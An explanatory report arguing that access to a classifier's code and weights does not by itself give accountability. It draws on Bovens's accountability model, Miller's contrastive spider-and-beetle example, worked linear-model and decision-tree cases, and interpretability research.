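# Why transparency alone does not give accountability: human-understandable explanations for machine-learning classifiers

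## What do transparency, explanation and accountability mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a lender's risk model sorts applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Police forces, courts and employers also use classifiers, mostly to inform a human decision. People who worry about these programs often ask organisations to publish the code, the data and the model itself. One reply is that an organisation can publish all of this and still nobody, including its own engineers, may be able to say why the program made a particular decision. A court or regulator that cannot find out why a decision was made will struggle to hold anyone accountable for it. Making this reply precise requires some knowledge of how classifiers work and clear definitions of transparency,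 explanation and accountability, which writers on the subject use loosely.

### How a classifier comes to its decisions

A training procedure, rather than a person, derives a machine-learning classifier's decision rule from past cases. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a loan model. The model's input is a set of features, which are measured properties of the case, such as income or age. Its training data are the records of earlier borrowers, including whether each repaid.

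The simplest models multiply each feature by a number, its weight, and add up the results. Suppose a lender's model gives income, in units of €10,000, a weight of 0.4 and missed payments a weight of −0.5, then adds a constant of −1. An applicant with an income of €50,000 and three missed payments scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns that score into a 38 per cent chance of repayment. The lender requires at least 50 per cent, so it refuses the loan.

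The weights start out arbitrary, and training corrects them case by case. The procedure takes a past borrower, computes the chance of repayment and compares it with what happened. If a borrower with the figures above repaid, the model should have given 100 per cent, so its estimate was 62 points too low. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, with larger shifts for features that had larger values. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on income rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 and the weight on missed payments moves from −0.50 to about −0.48. The same borrower would now score about −0.28, which is still a refusal but closer to approval. Over thousands of records, the weights settle on values that fit the past well, and the program applies them to new applicants.

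Zednik points out that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the values of the weights. In the invented example, no employee of the lender decided that a missed payment should count for −0.48.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions about features, where each answer leads either to another question or to a class. For example, a tree might first check whether a loan applicant has missed more than two payments. If so, it checks whether their income is above €60,000, and if it isn't, the result is a refusal. Training picks the questions and cut-off values that best separate past repayers from past defaulters. A short tree fits on a page and is a common example of an interpretable model, one that its makers keep simple enough for people to follow.

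A neural network is made of units, also called artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the last gives a score for each class, and the layers in between are called "hidden" layers. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes an image classifier whose early units detect diagonal lines and edges, which later layers combine until some units detect faces. Such a network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights.

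People name a network's inputs and outputs but not its hidden units. Training only reduces error in the final answer, so hidden units can compute any intermediate quantity that helps, whether or not it matches a human category. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, describes hidden variables to lay readers as concepts that the network itself arrives at, such as a novel combination of several other variables, and that have no human label.

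Researchers try to label units afterwards by looking for the images that activate each one most strongly, often with strange results. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two units that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One, in the next-to-last layer, reacted strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. The other reacted to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) measured this mixing of unrelated things in two layers of a network and found more of it in the deeper one.

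Part of the reason is geometrical. A network can represent the concept "animal" as a high value on one unit or as a particular combination of values across several, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that the first arrangement can be converted into the second without changing the system's visible behaviour. The network's non-linear functions somewhat favour one concept per unit, but they don't eliminate the combinations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, also allows that some concepts may be coherent, reusable pieces of information for the machine but have no natural human description.

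### Accountability, and the explanation it calls for

*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. In political talk, "accountable" mostly refers to the virtue and is used as praise, and the standards for it vary with the office, the period and the speaker's politics. The mechanism is an arrangement through which one party can call another to account after the fact. This is the sense that matters for classifiers, and an outsider can check whether such a mechanism exists.

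Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they can include rewards. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective at securing redress. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

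The account must also be given to somebody in particular. Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability because an organisation can publish its documents without any specific forum scrutinising them. He calls transparency "instrumental for accountability, but not constitutive of accountability".

Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but later work applies the definition to algorithms. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, uses it to organise a systematic review of the literature on algorithmic accountability, and Busuioc finds it directly applicable to decisions that public bodies make with the help of AI. In the loan example, the actor is the lender, perhaps together with the firm that sold it the model, but never the program itself. The forum may be a court, a financial regulator or the refused applicant. Busuioc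 adds that when an employee sees the model's output before deciding, the account has to cover both how the output was produced and what the employee did with it.

Busuioc divides the accountability process into information, explanation or justification, and consequences. Transparency belongs to the information phase. The explanation phase distinguishes accountability from transparency because it lets the forum probe the logic behind a decision.

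In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It is also a transfer of knowledge, which succeeds when the person who asked has enough information to understand the causes of the event. An explanation is therefore always addressed to someone. In Miller's running example, a program labels a picture a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs, and this explanation works for anyone who can count the legs. A justification, by contrast, gives reasons for thinking the decision is a good one, and Miller notes that it need not describe how the decision was actually made.

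In Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor must both explain and justify its conduct, and doing one does not guarantee the other. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a hiring model. The employer may be able to show which features lowered an applicant's score without showing that those features indicate a lack of integrity or warrant a rejection. Conversely, a lender could defend a refusal with good reasons that played no part in the computation.

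### Two senses of transparency

Writers on AI use "transparency" in two ways, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

In the first sense, a system is transparent when its internals are open to view. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, reviewed a wide range of declarations and policy papers and found this idea of openness in most of them. The Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, calls for access to source code, and a European Parliament document calls for openness about data and automated decisions as well. Williams and colleagues treat whether anyone can understand the disclosed material as a separate matter, which they call intelligibility.

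In the second sense, transparency requires that the audience can understand the information. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, call an object transparent to an audience when the audience can get relevant information about it, can understand that information, and finds it sufficient for a given purpose. On this view, an organisation that publishes everything in a form its audience finds incoherent is open but not transparent. Conversely, an agency that is not open can become transparent if a leak reveals its workings. Some legal texts also lean towards this sense, such as Recital 39 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, which links transparency to information that is "easily accessible and easy to understand". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)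 likewise links transparency to an affected person's right to understand why.

From here on, this report uses transparency in the first sense, meaning access to a system's code, weights, rules or data, whether or not anyone can understand them. This choice affects what it means to claim that transparency alone does not give accountability. In the second sense, the audience already understands what it needs to, so the claim is only that it may still lack the power to question anyone or impose consequences. That follows almost directly from Bovens's definition. In the first sense, the claim could turn out to be false. A court could have all the powers it needs and every weight in the model, and may still be unable to judge the decision. Someone who advocates transparency in the second sense need not disagree.

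### Three sources of opacity

The court might be stuck because the classifier is opaque. The usual starting point on opacity is *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which distinguishes three forms of it in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, and publication ends it. Hayes and colleagues list the usual motives as protecting intellectual property and stopping people from gaming the system. Secrecy does not depend on complexity. Busuioc observes that a vendor can keep even a decision tree, which people could easily read, as a trade secret.

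Technical illiteracy is another obstacle. Most people cannot read code, let alone a file of weights, and publishing either one does not give them that skill. A forum that lacks the skill can hire someone who has it.

The third form arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works, and hiring an expert does not remove it. A large model combines an enormous number of quantities, most of which correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a consideration. Miller notes that a programmer can easily write a program that combines a million variables into one decision, while a person looking for the reason behind it can hold about five to seven in working memory. Even experts who understand the learning algorithms and can build them therefore often cannot say why a model reached a particular decision. Zednik adds that the weights interact in non-linear ways, so somebody who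 knows each value may still be unable to predict their combined effect.

Zednik also remarks that developers usually have the weights and are often the first to ask for further explanation. This observation about practice comes without a count, but it isolates the third form better than anything else here. Developers have full access and ample training, so neither secrecy nor illiteracy explains why they still find their own systems hard to understand.

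Zednik treats opacity as relative to a person: a system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it did, and different people need different knowledge. A bank teller who types in applications needs to know what the fields mean. An engineer repairing the model may well want parameter values, but those are often the wrong kind of information for an applicant or a regulator.

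### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the argument is short.

1. To hold an organisation to account for a classifier's decision, a forum must judge the reasons for that decision.
2. A forum can judge reasons only if it understands them.
3. Access to the internals of a large model does not by itself supply that understanding.
4. Therefore access to the internals is not sufficient for accountability.

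Step 1 comes from Bovens's definition, which includes a duty to explain and justify and a forum that passes judgement. To cover both parts of that duty, "reasons" must include what in the application led the program to a refusal and why the lender may refuse on such a ground. Step 2 depends on what judging means. A court that endorses or condemns reasons it cannot follow is reacting to the outcome, or to the standing of whoever presented them, rather than judging the reasons. Step 3 is an empirical claim based on Burrell's third form of opacity. It applies only to large models, so a four-question decision tree that fits on one page is not a counterexample.

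The conclusion leaves open whether access is useful and whether accountability requires it. Kroll and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues quote, go further and hold that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The four steps support only the claim about sufficiency.

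## What does the spider-and-beetle example show?

If access to a model's internals does not provide understanding, something else must. Miller gives a small invented example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on a survey of more than 250 social science publications. In the example, a program automatically classifies entomologists' research images of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. The program uses physical features that a person could check, which Miller lists in a table.

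| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

With the table comes a short conversation in which a person questions the program about one picture, image J.

### The four questions

The person first asks why the program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle. The reply is that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. Miller sorts such replies using Aristotle's four kinds of cause. For a car tyre, the material cause is the rubber, the formal cause is the roundness, the efficient cause is the manufacturer, and the final cause is the purpose of moving a vehicle. The reply about legs gives a formal cause, the properties that make something a spider in the program's scheme. Miller suspects that most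 questions people ask about a classifier are about formal causes.

Next, the person asks why the program inferred eight legs instead of six. The program replies that it counted them, and highlights the legs on the image. This reply gives an efficient cause, since it explains where the input came from, not what makes an animal a spider. It is also the reply most likely to expose a mistake. Suppose image J showed a beetle, and the program had counted its two antennae as legs. The first reply would still sound sensible, and only the highlighted image would reveal the error.

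The person then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The cause here is the program's learning, which ended before it received image J. To answer a question like this, a program therefore needs a record of how it learned, separate from any record of how it classifies.

Last, the person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program did not choose that label. The reply is that its function is only to classify arthropods, which is a final cause. This answer leads back to the people who built the program, because they decided which labels it could give. It also hints at a weakness, since a program that must always pick one of the four labels would call an octopus a spider if it went by the number of legs.

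### Working the contrast through the table

Miller takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. In "why a spider rather than a beetle?", the fact is the label "spider" and the foil is the label "beetle". A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between them, which Lipton describes as something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

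In the table, spiders and beetles differ in legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings. The foil rules out only the stinger, which neither animal has. The contrast therefore leaves four features that the reply could cite, and choosing legs from among them requires a further selection step.

The table gives no reason to prefer legs, either, since any one of the four features separates the spider from all three other animals. On Hesslow's account, which Miller also reviews, a better answer would even cover as many of the differences as possible. The reason to prefer legs has to come from what the person asking can see and already knows. Most people can count legs in a photograph and know that spiders have eight, but few could find eight small eyes. Legs are also the right answer only if the program used them, and the table doesn't show whether it did.

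Legs and eyes don't help explain "why a bee rather than a fly?", because both insects have six legs and five eyes, including compound ones. The useful features are the stinger, which only the bee has, and the number of wings, which is four for the bee and two for the fly. For "why a fly rather than a beetle?", which Miller works through, the foil rules out every feature except the number of eyes. A spider and a bee differ in all five features, so the foil rules out none. The number of features the foil rules out therefore depends heavily on which two labels the person is comparing.

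The six legs may still be part of what leads the program to the label "bee", but the answer omits them because a fly has six legs too. The psychologist Denis Hilton calls this backgrounding, where a cause remains a cause but is irrelevant to the question. The legs would be relevant if the person had asked "why a bee rather than a spider?"

Someone who asks only "why a fly?" doesn't specify the alternative, or foil. Lipton argues that reading the question as "why a fly rather than not a fly?" doesn't help, because a proper answer would have to list all the causes. The problem is easier for a classifier than in everyday life because the classifier has a closed list of labels. In this table, five eyes rule out the spider and the beetle, and two wings rule out the bee, so two features are enough. With thousands of labels, the list of differences could become very long.

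### Evidence that explanations are contrastive

The first of Miller's four main findings is that people explain an event relative to some alternative. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, one group of participants described robots, and another explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that set the category apart from its alternative.

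The foil matters because an answer can work for one foil and fail for another. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well. People often leave the foil unstated, so the listener has to guess it.

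Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, tested how people make that guess. They split 200 participants into four groups and gave them all the same 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose the foil they thought a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other three groups judged either what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. So people seem to work out the foil by considering what else seemed likely once they knew the outcome. However, the participants chose from three prepared options and might have thought of other foils on their own.

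Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, all now superseded. Llama-3.1-70B's answers matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two smaller models in 6 and 5. The researchers conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. The person in Miller's dialogue does this in three of the four questions, naming a beetle, six legs and an octopus.

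*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) provides a more direct test, using programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. People who received them reported more trust and better understanding, although whether they preferred them depended on the scenario. In some scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who received none. The study used only two simple scenarios, and participants rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than testing it.

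Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber say that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports Ruben's objection that older theories of explanation could handle contrast anyway. These doubts have little force against the spider example, where the person states the foil. They also matter little for a refused loan, since the applicant almost certainly wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it.

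### Evidence that explanations are selected

The second finding is that people pick one or two causes out of many. Miller cites an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky used a story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, yet Hilton's diagram of it contains over 20 events and 30 causes. In one version, Mr Jones drives home by an unusual route, and in another he takes his usual route but leaves early. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only". They changed the route more often in the first version and the departure time more often in the second, which suggests that unusual events stand out as causes.

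The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is another example of this preference. Faulty seals seem to explain the explosion and oxygen in the atmosphere does not, though both were necessary for it. Oxygen is present at every launch, while most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

People also seem to favour simple explanations. When Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation to a combination of three separate causes. Lombrozo objected that the single cause may have seemed more probable, and ran similar experiments that told participants how common each disease was. The preference weakened but persisted, and people chose the combination only when it was much more probable.

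Other results conflict with this. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* discusses work by Zemla and colleagues on everyday explanations from Reddit, in which people's judgements did not show the expected preference for simplicity. A controlled follow-up, which gave participants either one of two causes or both, confirmed the discrepancy. Kulesza and colleagues, whom Miller also cites, varied the explanations that came with song recommendations. Participants understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. The evidence that people select causes when they explain things to each other seems strong, but it does not show that shorter explanations are always better for them.

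The usual argument for short answers is that working memory, the small store that holds information while a person thinks, is limited. For the limit of five to seven variables mentioned earlier, Miller's chapter for general readers cites an article entitled *The Magical Mystery Four*, a title that suggests a lower figure. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) also supports a lower figure. It describes the familiar seven as a rough estimate and rhetorical device, and argues for three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items remembered as one unit, such as a familiar word in place of its letters. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* treats how to define and measure the limit as still open. The arthropod table has five features, which is close to the limit on any of these figures, so a patient reader could manage without any selection.

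Selective explanations can mislead, as Miller illustrates with an invented case from air traffic control. A program warns that two aircraft will pass too close to each other, and its explanation gives a vertical separation of 350 metres. The controller knows that this is just above the minimum and dismisses the alert. Ninety seconds later the separation is down to 230 metres, because one of the aircraft was climbing, which the explanation left out. Miller concedes that no real system would omit something so important, but the case still shows how a short explanation with correct figures can keep someone from asking a question they would otherwise have asked.

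### Causes, statistics and the listener

Miller's third finding is that people want causes, and that probabilities and statistical patterns rarely satisfy them. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got only 50 per cent on an exam. Telling the student that most of the class scored about 50 per cent won't help much. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and explaining what went wrong in this student's own paper would be better still.

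In an eye-tracking study, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two balls colliding and asked what would have happened without the collision. Participants' eyes followed the path a ball would have taken, so they seemed to be simulating the alternative to judge the cause. Leddo and colleagues found that people's sense of a good explanation follows probability only loosely. Participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a more likely reason for going to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone.

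The reply about the training data gives a causal explanation of the program's behaviour, although it looks like an exception because it cites a statistic: almost all the eight-legged animals were labelled "spider". This statistic explains why the program links eight legs with spiders, but it is merely statistical information about the animals and doesn't explain why spiders have eight legs. Josephson and Josephson's example of a bag of red balls illustrates the difference. If every ball in the bag is red, that explains why someone drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red.

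This distinction is easy to miss with real classifiers. Vered and Miller (2018) point out in *What were you thinking?* that a correlation can support a forecast without identifying a cause. Their example is smoking, which is correlated with alcoholism but does not cause it. Similarly, a lender's program can refuse an applicant because of missed payments even if missed payments don't cause people to default. Citing the missed payments would correctly explain the refusal, but would not show whether they were a good reason for it.

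The fourth finding is that explanation is social, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a report about George, who had assaulted someone in a fight at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes they thought their partner did not know, so the two groups explained the same event differently.

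Irrelevant information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a later study, participants were told that the facts had been chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. People apparently assume that whoever gives them information has a reason for including it, and adjust their judgement accordingly.

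Miller draws on these findings to distinguish causal attribution, which is identifying the causes of an event, from explanation, which is conveying the relevant causes to somebody. A program that prints the whole chain of causes behind a label has done only causal attribution. An expert might build an explanation from the printout, but Miller doubts that most lay users could, however well the program presented it. The program's builders can't easily judge what would help these users either, because, Vered and Miller argue, experts are poor judges of what makes a good explanation for non-experts.

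### What the example assumes

Miller says the dialogue is idealised and "not intended to be realistic". Several of its simplifications affect how well its lesson applies to real systems.

The program is highly accurate and was trained on a large set of valid data. Users therefore mostly learn something true about arthropods from its explanations, and a sensible reply is usually correct. When a program makes mistakes or was trained on biased records, a sensible reply is much weaker evidence that the decision was right.

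The features also have names that people already use, so a person can ask the program about legs and get an answer about legs. An image classifier that starts from pixels has no such list of features, and its hidden units may not match anything a person could ask about. Before it could give the reply about eight legs, somebody would have to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to legs.

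Miller expects the classifier to need help producing the replies. Miller thinks the cleaner solution is a second, more abstract model, used only for explanation, that records which properties the program detected and which labels it gave. This model may only approximate the original, so the answers in the dialogue could differ from what the classifier did.

### From explanation to accountability

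*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* is about explanation in general, and its main practical concern is whether people understand and trust a system. In the chapter for general readers, Miller adds the link to accountability by arguing that holding people and organisations to account for their decisions requires the ability to explain why they made them. Under the chapter's working definition, a decision is explainable if someone can understand why it was made and how they could change the inputs to get a different answer.

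The second half of the definition requires more than a contrast. Eight legs distinguish a spider from a beetle. But an animal identical to the table's spider except for having six legs would match none of the four rows, so the table does not show whether the program would call it a beetle. In the loan example, the lender refused an applicant with three missed payments because the estimated chance of repayment was below the required 50 per cent. With two missed payments, the score would have been 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which gives exactly 50 per cent and an approval. "Three missed payments rather than two" therefore satisfies both halves of the definition.

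It also gives a forum something to examine. The applicant can check whether they really missed three payments. A regulator can ask why one missed payment should decide the matter, and a court can order the lender to reconsider if the reason is unlawful.

Miller illustrates this with a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on more than ten years of its own hiring decisions. The tool almost never shortlisted women, although gender was not an input, and the words "women" or "female" on a CV seemed to be enough for a rejection. An explanation would not have removed the bias, but an applicant who learned that the phrase "President of the Women in Computer Science Club" had counted against her would have had good grounds for a complaint.

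Miller argues that even an accurate model needs explanations, and gives the example of a disease for which one person in a million needs surgery. If a test that is 99 per cent accurate screens a million people, it will wrongly send about 10,000 of them to surgery. A doctor who could see the reason for each result might catch many of these errors. Miller also argues that human oversight needs explanations, because a person who wants to overrule a decision has to understand what is wrong with it. Miller says medical specialists rejected early diagnostic programs that performed very well, because the specialists were accountable for decisions they could not follow.

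The findings about selection raise a problem here because the organisation under scrutiny usually chooses which cause to mention. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it could pick a reason that discourages people from contesting the decision, such as a postcode that stands in for a legally protected characteristic. Miller allows that persuasion may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause when the aim is to win a user's trust. That may be tolerable in a film recommendation, but it would defeat the purpose of an account to a court, because the court would be judging a reason that did not produce the decision.

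Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations that people can challenge, backed by records that let outsiders check them. The person in Miller's dialogue can challenge the label, then the leg count, then the training data. An applicant can't challenge a refusal this way if the letter gives only one reason and there is nobody to answer a further question.

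## Why do weights or a decision tree not explain a decision?

The program in Miller's dialogue answers questions about its labels. An organisation that opens up a real classifier normally releases something like a file of weights, a decision tree or a set of rules instead. Anyone who has these can in principle recompute every decision, but they may still not know what made the difference in a particular one, even when the model has only two or three features.

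### A rule with three weights

Suppose a program tells spiders from beetles with this invented rule:

score = 1.0 × (legs − 7) − 0.5 × (wings − 1) + 0.25 × (eyes − 5)

A positive score gives the label "spider" and a negative one gives "beetle". The numbers 7, 1 and 5 are halfway between the values for the two animals in Miller's table. A spider has eight legs, no wings and eight eyes, so it gets 1.0 for its legs, 0.5 for its lack of wings and 0.75 for its eyes, for a total of 2.25. The beetle in the table scores −2.25.

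Someone who saw only the weights would rank wings above eyes. In the actual calculation, eyes contribute more than wings despite having half the weight, because the two animals differ by six eyes but only two wings. A weight gives the effect of one extra unit of a feature, but the feature's contribution to a particular decision also depends on how many units the animal has.

The size of a weight also depends on the feature's unit. The lender's model described earlier has a weight of 0.4 on income, in units of €10,000. If the lender recorded income in single euros, the same model would have a weight of 0.00004, and income would look irrelevant beside the −0.5 for each missed payment. Statisticians often rescale features to a common spread before comparing weights. This removes the problem with units, but the rescaled weights still describe applicants in general, not the one who was refused.

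Contributions are a better guide than weights, but they depend on what the animal is compared with. Multiplying out the brackets turns the rule into legs − 0.5 × wings + 0.25 × eyes − 7.75, which gives every animal the same score as before. Now wings contribute nothing to the spider's score, because it has none. Both versions are correct, but the original compares the spider with an imaginary animal halfway between a spider and a beetle, while the new one compares it with an animal that has no legs, wings or eyes. The weights don't determine which comparison to use, so the person asking has to supply the foil.

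Even with the right comparison, the largest contribution need not be the reason. Legs have both the largest weight and the largest contribution, but "because it has eight legs" is not a sufficient explanation. With six legs, the same animal would score −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, and the program would still classify it as a spider. An eight-legged animal with a beetle's wings and eyes would score 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the program would classify it as a beetle. As long as each feature has either the spider's value or the beetle's, any two features outweigh the third, so the rule amounts to a majority vote in which legs, wings and eyes count equally. Few people would guess this from weights of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.25. A correct answer to "why a spider rather than a beetle?" would have to name two features, such as the eight legs and the eight eyes.

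A patient reader can find this out by trying all eight combinations. With 30 such features there would be more than a billion.

The sign of a weight can mislead too. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably people in these groups are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so without those features, vaccination indicates higher risk. A reader could take the positive weight as evidence that vaccines cause flu.

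These problems also affect models used in practice. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains credit models with logistic regression, the same kind of model as the lender's, and cites interpretability as a reason. Experiments are needed to show whether people catch more errors when they can see a model's coefficients.

### When the inputs are pixels

The features in the invented rule have names, but a classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers. These give the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, and none of them is a number of legs. A linear model would have a separate weight for each number, such as the redness of a point near the top left corner. That point can lie on a spider's leg in one photograph and on a leaf in the next, so knowing its exact contribution to the score doesn't help someone who wants to know about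 legs.

A neural network can combine pixels into more useful quantities, but the effect of each weight on the result then depends on the photograph. Suppose a unit multiplies its first input by 1 and its second by −2, adds the two, and outputs zero if the total is negative. If both inputs are 1, the total is −1 and the output is zero. Raising the first weight to 1.5 only brings the total to −0.5, so the output is still zero. If the second input is 0 instead, the same change raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

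Reading a million weights at one per second would take eleven and a half days, and reading a billion would take almost 32 years. Even after reading them all, the reader would not have found a weight that stands for "eight legs".

Linear models are not always easier to interpret than deep networks. Lipton observes that they often match the accuracy of deep networks only after engineers turn the raw data into elaborate features. A weight on a feature that nobody can interpret is no more helpful than a weight on a pixel.

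### What makes a model interpretable

Lipton argues that people use "interpretable" for several different properties and separates three of them:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure. For linear models, for example, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, while no such guarantee exists for deep networks.

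Lipton groups these under "transparency", meaning an understanding of how a model works rather than just access to it. He contrasts them with post-hoc explanations, which can give useful information about a decision without showing how the model reached it. People's explanations of their own decisions are post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the workings of a brain. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

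The spider rule does well on all three counts. Anyone can work through it in a minute, its features have names, and the training of linear rules is well understood. Yet a reader who follows every step can still give the wrong reason for the label, as the six-legged spider shows. The three properties describe how easily people can follow a model's calculation, and following it helps them explain a decision but is not enough to explain it.

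Lipton also denies that any type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. How hard a tree is to understand depends on whether the aim is to follow one decision or to grasp the whole model. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million endings, but each decision takes only 20 steps. A person could easily follow one path without knowing the rest of the tree, but would need the rest to tell which steps on that path mattered.

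### The path through a decision tree

Decision trees are widely considered easy to understand. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman's verdict that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability. The usual view is that the path from the first question to the result is a short explanation of the decision.

The path through a decision tree can include conditions that are not reasons for the result. For example, a tree might first check for wings and label any winged animal "not a spider". It then checks the legs of wingless animals, labelling those with six legs "not a spider" and those with eight "spider". A wingless beetle, such as a female glow-worm, is labelled "not a spider" by the path "no wings, six legs". Its six legs are enough to determine the label, because a six-legged animal with wings would get the same one. The lack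 of wings even counts in favour of "spider", since only wingless animals can get that label. Someone who reads the path as a list of reasons would wrongly take the lack of wings as a reason for "not a spider".

The same three researchers define the problem precisely in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). For a given input, a set of features is sufficient if the model gives the same class to every possible input with the same values for those features. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break this guarantee. The conditions on a path are always sufficient, because they lead to the result. When they are not minimal, the path is redundant. The paper states explanations in terms of the tree's own conditions, such as "income below €60,000", so that one explanation covers everybody who follows the same path.

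One decision tree for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes has a path for people with two prior offences who are 25 or younger and have no juvenile crimes. It predicts that they will reoffend. The tree makes the same prediction for people with two priors in that age group who do have juvenile crimes, so a juvenile record makes no difference for this group. Yet a defendant given this path as an explanation would find a clean juvenile record listed among the grounds for the prediction.

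Izza and colleagues prove that for some tasks every accurate tree must contain redundant paths, and that there is no limit to the redundancy, so better training cannot always remove it. Suppose a bank flags a payment if at least one of m warning signs is present. If the first sign the tree checks is present, the tree flags the payment, and if it is absent, the same task remains with m − 1 signs. The tree therefore has to check the signs one by one. A payment that shows only the last sign gets a path with m conditions (m − 1 absent signs and one present), although the present sign alone is enough to flag it. With 200 signs, this path is 200 times longer than necessary. Checking the signs in a different order only changes which payments get the long paths.

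A decision tree has to test conditions in some order, so a path can mix the conditions that determine the result with others that are there only because they were tested first. A tree avoids this only if the conditions on every path form a minimal set, which the researchers argue is very unlikely in practice.

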